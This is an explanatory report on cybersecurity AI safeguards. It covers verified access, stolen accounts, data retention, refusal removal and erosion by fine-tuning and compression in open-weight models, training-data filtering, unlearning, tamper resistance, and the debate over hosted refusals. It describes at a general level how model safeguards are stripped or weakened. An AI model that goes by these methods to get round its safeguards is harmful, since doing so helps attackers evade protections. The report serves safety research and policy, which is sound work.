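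No published test appears to compare how often models refuse malware analysis or incident response before and after verification, and Anthropic does not appear to have published any before-and-after figures for its programme. The fall from 2% to 0.2% in the invented example is therefore a guess about what verification could achieve.

### Approval during an incident

Verification helps little if a defender first applies during an attack. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Hugging Face's whole investigation took only a few days.

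A team that plans ahead can apply early, and two days is not long to wait. But approval alone may not reduce refusals. On Anthropic's enterprise and API plans, an administrator must assign the access to particular staff or workspaces. OpenAI also leaves reduced refusals off until an administrator enables them, and users of its Codex coding tool who sign in through ChatGPT must then switch them on. A team that has not practised these steps could be approved and still meet refusals during a break-in.

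Users can also lose access after approval. OpenAI says it removed access from some individual Blue accounts after a technical fault in its verification process. It invited those users to apply again but did not promise to approve them. An individual who loses every security key can recover the account with a saved recovery code, but only after a 48-hour wait. A defender who depends on verified access would be wise to have a second option.

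### Small, independent and foreign defenders

Blue and Defense Access cover most defensive work, but an independent penetration tester has to join or set up an organisation to apply for either company's offensive tiers. Anthropic accepts small testing firms without a recognised accreditation if they have been registered for at least a year and have at least two certified testers, so a new firm or a consultant who works alone would not qualify.

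Small businesses often pay an outside firm to protect them, but Anthropic's tiers cover only work on the applicant's own systems. A firm needs separate approval to serve clients. With that approval, its staff may use Claude for a client, but the client may not prompt the model or see its raw output. OpenAI also limits Daybreak to internal work and directs firms that serve customers to a partner programme.

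Foreign defenders also depend on decisions by the companies and the US government. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. June's export controls required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals from Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations first. Anthropic also reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, and this might deter a foreign electricity company from describing its weak points.

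To reach some of these defenders, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services in the United States and abroad. OpenAI has also offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to defend civilian infrastructure. But subsidies do not help an individual who fails the identity check or lives in an excluded region.

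### Stolen accounts

A verified account is more valuable to an attacker than an ordinary one, because the service will fulfill more of its requests. One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a tool that bypasses the prompts protecting stored passwords on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied it, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused even with Blue. A criminal could use this tool to take over other people's accounts.

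In the worked example, a few stolen accounts could more than double the number of missed attacks. If 10 of the 100 malicious requests came from stolen verified accounts and the relaxed classifier caught only 30% of those 10, the service would miss 11.5 malicious requests on average instead of five.

Both companies therefore make verified accounts harder to steal. Individuals in Daybreak need a physical security key, and a passkey saved on a phone does not count. Anthropic requires Defense Access organisations to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses.

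These measures secure the login, but they do not protect against a dishonest employee or an attacker who controls a computer where a verified user is already signed in. Monitoring could catch some of these cases, which is one reason for the companies to record what verified users do.

### Evidence that cannot leave the premises

Those records create a problem for defenders who handle confidential evidence. According to Forrester, at launch Anthropic required all Fable 5 traffic to be retained for 30 days. An attack log may contain stolen credentials, patients' details, or material that a court or contract forbids the team to share. Even a team that trusts the provider may have no right to give it this data.

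Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the retained data in cloud systems they control, under a scheme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The scheme was not yet generally available in early December 2026. OpenAI separately offers zero data retention, and it generally requires projects that use this with GPT-6 Cyber to add an arrangement called Private Safety Processing. These options may satisfy an organisation concerned about how long a provider keeps its data. They don't help if the evidence isn't allowed to leave the building, because a hosted model has to receive it to analyse it.

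## How lasting are refusals in a model that anyone can download?

Refusals in a downloadable model last only as long as the people who hold copies want to keep them. In August 2025 OpenAI trained a copy of its open-weight model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, and the copy kept its general ability. Refusals can also weaken by accident when an organisation customises or compresses a model. Recent measurements of this effect vary widely, and a few models became stricter.

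### Why trained refusals give way

Refusal training makes a model more likely to decline certain requests but removes little of the related information it learned earlier. Further training can therefore make the model answer those requests again without adding new information, and this takes far less work than building a model from scratch.

Researchers have some idea why this tendency shifts so easily. Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that refusal seems to depend largely on the first few words of a reply. *SafeTune* (2026) summarises work that traces safe behaviour to a narrow set of changes in the weights, which training for other tasks can overwrite. The details are not settled, and Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, cites a study that could not cleanly separate the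 parts of a model that matter for safety from those that support its general abilities.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model gave more harmful answers after fine-tuning on harmless general questions and answers. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safeguards.

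Government testers now assume that a determined user can remove refusals. CAISI wrote in July 2026 that people who self-host an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks. AISI describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" by anyone with access to the weights. AISI also says safeguards hardly hindered its own cyber tests of recent open-weight models, so an attacker might not need to remove them.

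Discussions of this problem often confuse three kinds of change to a model. Removing refusals makes the model answer questions it already had the ability to answer. Teaching it a new harmful skill requires specialist data and more computing power. Refusals can also weaken by accident when an organisation changes a model for an ordinary purpose.

### OpenAI's test of an altered copy

Developers of open-weight models have usually estimated the risk of misuse by reporting how often the model refuses unsafe prompts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that this refusal rate describes only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter. A developer cannot recall published weights, so it needs to find out before release what an altered copy could do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore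 calls for testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of a million dollars or more but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They removed only the refusals from one copy of the larger of the two gpt-oss models. That copy refused close to 0% of unsafe prompts, and the researchers found that it could keep its scores on general tests such as GPQA. They then made copies with extra training in biology or cybersecurity.

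| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals before the change | Every question in one set about biological threats, few elsewhere | None in these tests |
| Effect of the change | Large gains on many tests | A slight gain on the hardest competition problems, within the margin of error |
| Compared with OpenAI's closed model o3 | One point better on one internal test and worse on the rest; about equal on SecureBio's tests | No better on any test |
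| Compared with other open-weight models | Slightly ahead overall | Not compared |

On the set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, so its score did not reflect its ability. The altered copy scored above the rough 20% baseline for human experts. That gain came partly from ending the refusals and partly from new skill, but the published score does not show how much came from each. The altered copy still did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

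Removing refusals did not improve the model's results in the cyber tests because the released model had never refused them. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2 also refused none of its exploit-building tasks. An attacker would therefore gain more from removing refusals of biology requests, or of requests that state a malicious purpose, than from removing refusals of technical security work. The extra cyber training helped little because the model mostly failed for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches. In simulated networks, neither the gpt-oss models nor o3 completed an attack without hints.

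The comparison with other open-weight models probably makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. Wallace and colleagues gave only their own model the extra training and tools, and acknowledge that this understates what altered copies of the others could do. But a real attacker might have better data or tools than they did. Their cyber training, for example, included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

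OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered copies did not reach the level the company calls High. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of its biology tests. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the model. OpenAI was judging its own product, though SecureBio took part in some of the biology testing.

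Wallace and colleagues recognise a weakness in comparing each release with what is already available. If every new open-weight model is only slightly more capable than the last, each one passes the comparison, yet the small increases can still add up to a dangerous level. They therefore advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well.

OpenAI's reassuring result applies to a model from mid-2025. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI will remove o3, the main model it used for comparison, from the API on 11 December 2026. A copy of the newer GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed would presumably be far more capable than anything OpenAI tested.

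### Ordinary customisation

Many organisations fine-tune a local model to make it better at their own kind of work. Doing so might unintentionally weaken its refusals, and Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that most of these organisations probably do not know this.

Fraser and colleagues, at the National Research Council of Canada, trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general question-and-answer datasets that contained nothing about safety. They then sent 440 unsafe requests to versions saved at different stages of training. In every case, the fine-tuned model complied with substantially more of these requests than the original. When they instead trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, compliance rose much less, so the weakening of refusals seems to come from the new material rather than from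 training itself. Chance also plays a part. In the most variable case, repeated runs on the same material gave compliance rates from 73% to 82%.

A year later, some of the same researchers got a milder result. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models on tasks with answers they could check, such as school mathematics and science questions. Harmful answers generally became more common early in training and then less common. By the end, the two models with eight billion parameters were about as safe as when they started, and Qwen-3-4B was safer. Only Llama-3.2-1B got worse on average. The final version matters most in practice because it usually does the task best and is the one an organisation would use.

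Some of the apparent damage in such studies comes from the way researchers measure it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained to answer with a single letter or word sometimes gave such answers to unsafe requests, and an automated judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Paramkusham found that one model's refusals only appeared to collapse because his program missed many of them. It searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" but did not match the curly apostrophe the model used, so it counted many refusals as compliance.

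With that error corrected, Paramkusham found only a modest effect in small models adapted to health, law and finance. Among models that were initially safe, compliance with harmful requests rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points, and by 10.3 points in the worst case, a Gemma model adapted to healthcare. *SafeGene* (2026) reports a larger average rise across five model families, with the attack success rate increasing from 32.2% to 39.9%. The figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different prompts and models.

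A hospital choosing a medical version of an open-weight model can't be sure that it is as safe as the original. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compared two Qwen3 models with medical versions built from them. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant safety benefit from medical training overall. One family of medical models, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than its general counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

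Part of this variation may depend on how the developer trained the model. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that refusals last better when the original safety examples are less similar to the later training data. If so, the same customisation could weaken refusals in one model but not in another, and a customer could not predict which without seeing the developer's safety data.

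Fine-tuning a model for security work can also make it easier to manipulate. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on cybersecurity data scored up to 92.5% on a test of security knowledge but became more vulnerable to attacks such as prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains instructions meant to take control of it. An incident responder might welcome fewer refusals, but a model with this weakness could obey commands hidden in an attacker's script. The study's training data imitated malicious material, so a team that trained a model on its own incident reports might see a smaller effect.

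### Compression

Even an organisation that never trains a model may use a changed copy. Models run on laptops and phones usually have weights compressed to about four bits each, often by someone other than the developer. Compression causes small rounding errors throughout the model, which can affect refusals even when ordinary answers remain good.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 45 compressed copies of six models, none much larger than seven billion parameters. In nine copies, the quality of ordinary answers held up or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. An organisation that checked only quality would probably have approved all nine.

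| Compression | Copies tested | Quality held but refusals fell by 10 points or more | Largest change in refusals, by AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| GGUF, 6-bit | 6 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| GGUF, 5-bit | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 4-bit | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 3-bit | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| GGUF, 2-bit | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| Two other 4-bit methods | 11 | 7 | 56.8 points |

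GGUF is a family of file formats that many local tools use. The 68-point figure comes from a second way Kadadekar measured refusals, and the AI judge's largest figure is lower. On either measure, the change in refusals among copies with four bits per weight ranged from almost none to a collapse, so the number of bits is a poor predictor of whether refusals survive.

Kaya reached the same conclusion in tests of three small models, one of which became stricter. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, and a common 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. In a different test, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

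Llama-3.2-3B appears in both studies. Kadadekar's two other 4-bit methods cut its refusals by more than 20 points, while Kaya's copy refused more jailbreaks. The studies used different prompts, so compression may not explain the whole difference. But Kaya also changed the weights at random by the same amount as 4-bit rounding does, and on average this changed refusals very little. The effect depends on the particular rounding errors, so an organisation has to test the exact copy it plans to use.

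These findings also limit what a defender can learn about GLM-5.2 from CAISI's results. CAISI tested an 8-bit version, but Hugging Face used a version compressed to about four bits to investigate its break-in. GLM-5.2 is roughly a hundred times larger than the biggest models in Kadadekar's study and may be less sensitive to rounding, but neither study tested a model close to its size.

The choice of model can still matter more than compression. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that five uncompressed models refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of harmful medical requests, a larger gap than any change caused by compression. Meditron-7B, which refused the fewest requests, went from refusing 10.2% to 7.3% when compressed to four bits.

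### System prompts and checking a changed copy

Changing the system prompt does not alter a model's weights, so an organisation can undo the effect by restoring the old prompt. The effect can still be large, as it was for three of the models in Weidener and colleagues' biology tests. A company that writes a prompt to set its assistant's tone could unintentionally change what the assistant refuses.

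The obvious precaution is to send the same prompts to the model before and after any change and compare refusal rates. The prompts should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a test with only harmful requests would make Kaya's stricter Llama look like an improvement.

A few changed answers are not enough to show a problem. Kaya found that 8-bit compression changed the judged outcome for 3% to 10% of prompts, even though overall rates stayed about the same. If a share d of outcomes flips at random in either direction, the standard error of the change in the refusal rate over n prompts is about √(d/n). With d = 0.10, chance alone could shift the rate by nearly nine points over 50 prompts, or about three points over 400. For Llama, Kaya found that 54 prompts moved from compliance to refusal and 13 moved the other way. This net change of about ten points is well outside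 that range.

### Fine-tuning on a provider's service

Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own examples while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company can inspect the examples, test the result and keep its classifiers running, none of which a developer can do once a customer has downloaded the weights.

Microsoft does the first two of these automatically. If its checks find harmful content above a set level in the training data, the job fails and the customer sees which categories caused the problem. Microsoft also tests the finished model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. For one of its hosting arrangements, Microsoft specifies that customers cannot download the fine-tuned model.

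Inspecting the data is not enough because, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* points out, harmless examples can weaken refusals while passing every filter for harmful content. Testing the finished model is therefore more useful, and classifiers provide some protection if that test misses something. In the invented example from the start, the model declined 5% of requests and the service blocked 30%. Fine-tuning that removed all the model's own refusals would lower the hosted rate only from 33.5% to 30%, but would lower the self-hosted rate from 5% to zero.

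Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned a hosted model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, on the same harmless material that had weakened the two open-weight models, but on average it complied with fewer unsafe requests than before. The service's log recorded a check against OpenAI's usage policies before the new model became available. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards to the process, but they could not tell whether these acted during training or when the model answered. Although the fine-tuned model complied less often, some of its answers were more abusive than anything they had seen from the original.

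The provider's oversight also disrupted the experiment. Partway through, OpenAI warned the researchers that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of their test questions asked for political persuasion. They could not resolve the matter before their deadline, so they dropped those questions from the remaining tests.

OpenAI is phasing out this middle option. In May 2026 it closed self-service fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new jobs. Existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires their base models. Customers who want a model trained on their own material can go to another provider or fine-tune an open-weight model themselves. If they do it themselves, they will also have to check whether the model's refusals have changed.

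## Can a safeguard be trained into the weights so that it stays?

Present evidence suggests that a safeguard can only partly be made to stay. Refusals can be removed because the knowledge behind them stays in the model, so the most durable approach so far is to keep that knowledge out from the start. In biology, models built this way have withstood far more retraining than models with other safeguards, but that much retraining costs less than $100 in computing time. In security, the main commercial attempt is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Removing cyberattack material lowered its score on an exploit test only from 90.5% to 81.0%.

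### Measuring tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is the amount of further training a model needs to reach a given level of harmful ability. Any figure depends on the level chosen and how the tester counts training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, count the tokens (words or fragments of words) of medical text that a model must train on before it predicts such text as well as a model with no safeguard. Other researchers count training steps, computing operations or money. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, find that the field has no standard test, which makes results hard to compare.

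They also point out that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard. Saying that a model "resists tampering" therefore means little unless we know how much training and data the testers used.

A successful attempt to break a safeguard is stronger evidence of the model's resistance than a failed one. Resistance here means the smallest amount of training that could restore the harmful ability by any method. If a tester restores it with a million tokens, the resistance is at most a million tokens, and no later test can raise that limit. If the tester fails, a longer run, better data or a different method might still succeed, and nobody can test every possibility.

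Outside testers have usually found defences less durable than their inventors reported. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best ones last only several hundred training steps.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

The best-known test of filtering comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and AISI. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model saw all the data. For the others, a program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest filter dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training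 and 9.4% from the final stage. A milder version used a classifier to put harmless documents back in the final stage. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public benchmark of harmless knowledge related to biological threats, which does not measure whether a model could help build a weapon. They had to repair the benchmark first, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They showed no measurable loss on tests of reading, common sense and subjects outside biology.

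The filtered models then went through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. They resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Further training on harmless text also left the filtered models' safeguard unchanged, though it quickly undid the safeguards added afterwards. An organisation that customises a filtered model is therefore less likely to weaken its safeguard by accident.

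Filtering training data limits what a model learns, but the model can still use information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about biological threats well. A model with a search tool could therefore recover much of the missing knowledge, although a person with the same tool could find it too. Circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, did stop models from using the abstracts. But no defence worked when the testers combined further training with supplied text.

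#### Is 305 million tokens a lot?

O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone equipped to run 100 steps of training can probably run many more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing time and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. They treat roughly 305 million tokens as enough to restore the lost ability, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe the models as still resistant at that point. On either reading, computing power is not much of an obstacle.

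Suitable training data may be a larger expense. The benchmark and documents that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly hazardous material should be harder to collect. This protection would weaken if somebody assembled and shared such a collection, because others could then use it without paying to build their own.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to three billion parameters that predict the sequences of proteins instead of words, and left viral proteins out of the training data. The models got worse at tasks involving viral proteins and stayed about as good at other tasks. Training them on the missing proteins, which were available, restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost at most about $80.

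#### Finer filters and larger models

Dropping whole documents also discards harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a safe stand-in for a hazardous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models, which is encouraging, but the largest open-weight models now have more than a thousand times as many parameters as their largest.

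In the study, the token-filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did. This is evidence against the worry that a model must understand a hazard to refuse requests about it. A developer could therefore use filtering and refusal training together.

Filtering can also fail. Casper and colleagues cite a finding by Wallace and colleagues that a filter was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell why one filter works and another doesn't.

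### Removing knowledge after training

A developer has to choose a filter before paying for a long training run. Unlearning, which removes knowledge from a finished model, is much cheaper. The developer collects examples of hazardous and harmless text, then adjusts the weights to disrupt how the model processes the hazardous text while preserving how it processes the harmless text.

Unlearning lowers the model's score on hazardous questions, but *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) warns that a low score immediately afterward may mean the knowledge has been suppressed rather than lastingly removed. If it is only suppressed, a little further training can bring it back.

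Glarou and Jaggi compared unlearning with filtering, again using medicine as the stand-in. They also tried suppressing the knowledge during training. After every 50 ordinary steps on filtered data, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then needed to match an unfiltered model.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
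|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Unlearning added little to filtering at any model size. Suppression during training made the largest model 20 times as resistant, and the advantage grew with model size. Suppression did some damage to performance on biology, the closest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to preserve, but hardly affected performance on general text.

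Despite the twentyfold improvement, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion on which the largest model was originally trained. A claim of resistance must also specify which ability was restored. Document filtering was undone after 0.10 million tokens here, yet O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 305 million. The models and subjects differed, and so did the test of whether the ability had returned. A model can probably get better at predicting medical text by picking up its vocabulary and style, long before it can answer difficult questions.

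### Training a model to resist later changes

Some developers leave the knowledge in place and try to make the refusals harder to remove. One approach is to simulate an attacker's changes during safety training and adjust the weights until the simulated attack fails. This trains the model to resist tampering, but only the kinds its developer thought to simulate.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. It counted only altered copies that kept at least 90% of their score on a general knowledge test, because a badly damaged model may comply without being useful.

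Every model failed at least one test, with a worst score above 0.74. One defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's general knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any tampering, a loss few users would accept.

Hossain and colleagues also show how much the attack budget matters. Against a deliberately weakened attack, a tuned version of a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. The full-strength attack raised every tuned model's score to at least 0.82. A developer could make the defence look excellent by publishing only the result of the weaker test.

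Most of these models had eight billion parameters or fewer, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, were just as easy to alter in early tests. The results concern refusals, so they do not show that filtering would fail in the same way.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API in October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. According to the Kimi launch post, the model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Moonshot saw the model's ability to exploit software flaws rise steadily during this extra training, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks that it rewarded the model for completing. It removed both for the public release and kept ordinary coding tasks.

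Moonshot measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
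| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The model failed 19.0% of tasks, up from 9.5%. The released model is still far better at building exploits than K3, and an attacker who wants a higher score can download DeepSeek's model instead.

The measured reduction may also be based on very few tasks. All four scores exactly fit a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 18, 17 and 7 solved, though a multiple of 21 would fit too. If there were 21, the model solved only two fewer tasks after the cuts, which could easily be chance. With 63 tasks the difference would be six, which would at best just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

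AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes Moonshot as saying it does not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot argues that K3.1 Pro meets this aim because it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The aim is modest, because the model could meet it and still be dangerous.

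The main unanswered question is whether further training after release restores the ability. Moonshot's comparison covers the model as released, but anyone who downloads it can change it. OpenAI tested altered copies of gpt-oss before release, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test. There is also reason to doubt that the effect of the cuts would last. K3.1 Pro started from K3, which already solved a third of the tasks, so the cuts affected only the training that came after K3. They did not produce a model that had never seen the material, as *Deep Ignorance* did.

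No outside test of the reduction appears to have been published by early December 2026. CAISI has tested the predecessor, which scored 32% on ExploitBench, and could run the same benchmark on K3.1 Pro. That would independently measure the new model's ability but not the reduction, because only Moonshot has the version trained without the cuts. Outsiders could still test whether further training raises the released model's score.

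### Why security is harder to filter than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Much hazardous biology fits this description. A model is unlikely to work out a particular laboratory finding about a virus from novels, news and school textbooks.

Building an exploit depends more on skill. A programmer who can trace how a program uses memory, work out why it crashed and test a fix already has much of what an attacker needs. Filtering out all the training data that teaches those skills would leave a poor coding model, and coding is one of the main reasons people use these models. Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive security as a case where it is unclear whether filtering can separate the harmful ability from the useful one.

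Moonshot's scores suggest how large the overlap is. The further training raised the score by 57.2 points over K3 without the cuts and by 47.7 points with them, about five-sixths as much. Some security material may have got through the filter, but ordinary coding practice probably accounts for much of the improvement.

Security tasks also tend to supply the information that a filter would remove. An agent looking for a flaw usually has access to the program, as in Moonshot's test, and can run it to check each guess. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well in biology when the answer was in the prompt, so a filtered security model would presumably also benefit from the information it is given.

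### What missing knowledge costs defenders

A company can lift a refusal for a verified user, but it can't restore knowledge that the model never learned. The earlier formula can include this difference. If a is the chance that a model could complete a request correctly when nothing stops it, the chance that the user gets useful help is

a(1 − m)(1 − s).

Suppose a is 0.9 and, as in the first invented example, the model declines 5% of requests and the service blocks 30%. An ordinary user then gets useful help 60% of the time. Verification that removes the service's blocks raises this to 86%. If filtering lowers a to 0.6, the verified user gets useful help only 57% of the time, and no approval can raise it above 60%. An attacker with a modified copy that never refuses faces the same 60% limit, which is the reason to filter.

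The limit may be easier for attackers to escape than for defenders. A well-funded group can retrain the model or switch to another one, while a hospital's small security team may lack the time and skill to do either. For K3.1 Pro, the loss to both sides is probably small. Moonshot argues that open weights help organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. But its test measured only exploits, not whether the cuts also made the model worse at finding and repairing flaws.

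Developers could reduce this drawback by making the knowledge removable. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added small modules to a model and directed most of what it learned about each sensitive subject into one of them. Deleting the cybersecurity module left a model much like one trained on filtered data, while keeping it preserved the knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a similar method that needs some extra computing power but works better when some hazardous documents are unlabelled. A developer could publish the weights without the cybersecurity module and offer the complete model to verified users on its own service.

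This would not help a responder whose evidence must stay on the premises, unless the developer also handed over the module, which could then leak. The method is also unproven for practical security work. Roland and colleagues trained their module on research papers and measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could analyse malware or build an exploit. Their test of resistance used only about half a million tokens, and they expect that a larger effort would recover part of the ability.

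Defenders can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a hosted service could give trusted users access to a database of dual-use material, which a filtered model could read when needed. A team with a local model could do the same with its own malware reports. This should work for facts about a known attack, but reports may not make up for the model's lack of practice when the team faces a flaw nobody has described.

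## Do refusals by hosted services still hinder attackers?

Refusals by the leading hosted services probably still hinder attackers, because they deny them the help of models that are several months ahead of any downloadable model. In July 2026 AISI estimated this lead at four to seven months for security work, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Where an open-weight model already does a job well enough, a refusal does little to stop an attacker and mainly hinders defenders. There is little public evidence about which models attackers use.

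### The case against strict refusals

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that attackers are unlikely to rely much on hosted models, where dedicated teams watch for and block them. They can instead use open-weight models, which are only a few months behind. An open-weight model with its refusals removed and added training in attack techniques can be more useful to an attacker than a hosted one. If Saxe is right, strict refusals by hosted services mostly take a good tool away from defenders.

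He accepts that attackers can use strong models to find flaws and break into networks, but he expects defenders to gain more from wide access because they far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. Defenders also have more reason to adopt AI quickly, since a skilled and well-funded team of attackers can already get into almost any organisation without it.

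Saxe therefore wants hosted services to offer their full cyber abilities widely, while monitoring use and responding quickly to abuse. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He admits that this would help some attackers, but thinks it is more dangerous for democracies to depend on Chinese models that run commands on their servers.

The case for restriction depends on the lead of closed models over those without the same safeguards. AISI describes this lead as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without those safeguards. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview for this reason in April 2026. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders given access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If everyone had received the same access, attackers could have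 started looking for vulnerabilities on the same day as defenders.

The two sides disagree about how much the lead matters, who makes better use of it, and whether monitoring would be enough without refusals.

### How far ahead the hosted models are

AISI measured the capability gap, the time an open-weight model takes to match a hosted one, in two ways. It gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as web exploitation and cryptography, with five attempts at each. The tasks range in difficulty from those suited to a technical person who knows little about security to those suited to an expert with over ten years' experience. AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

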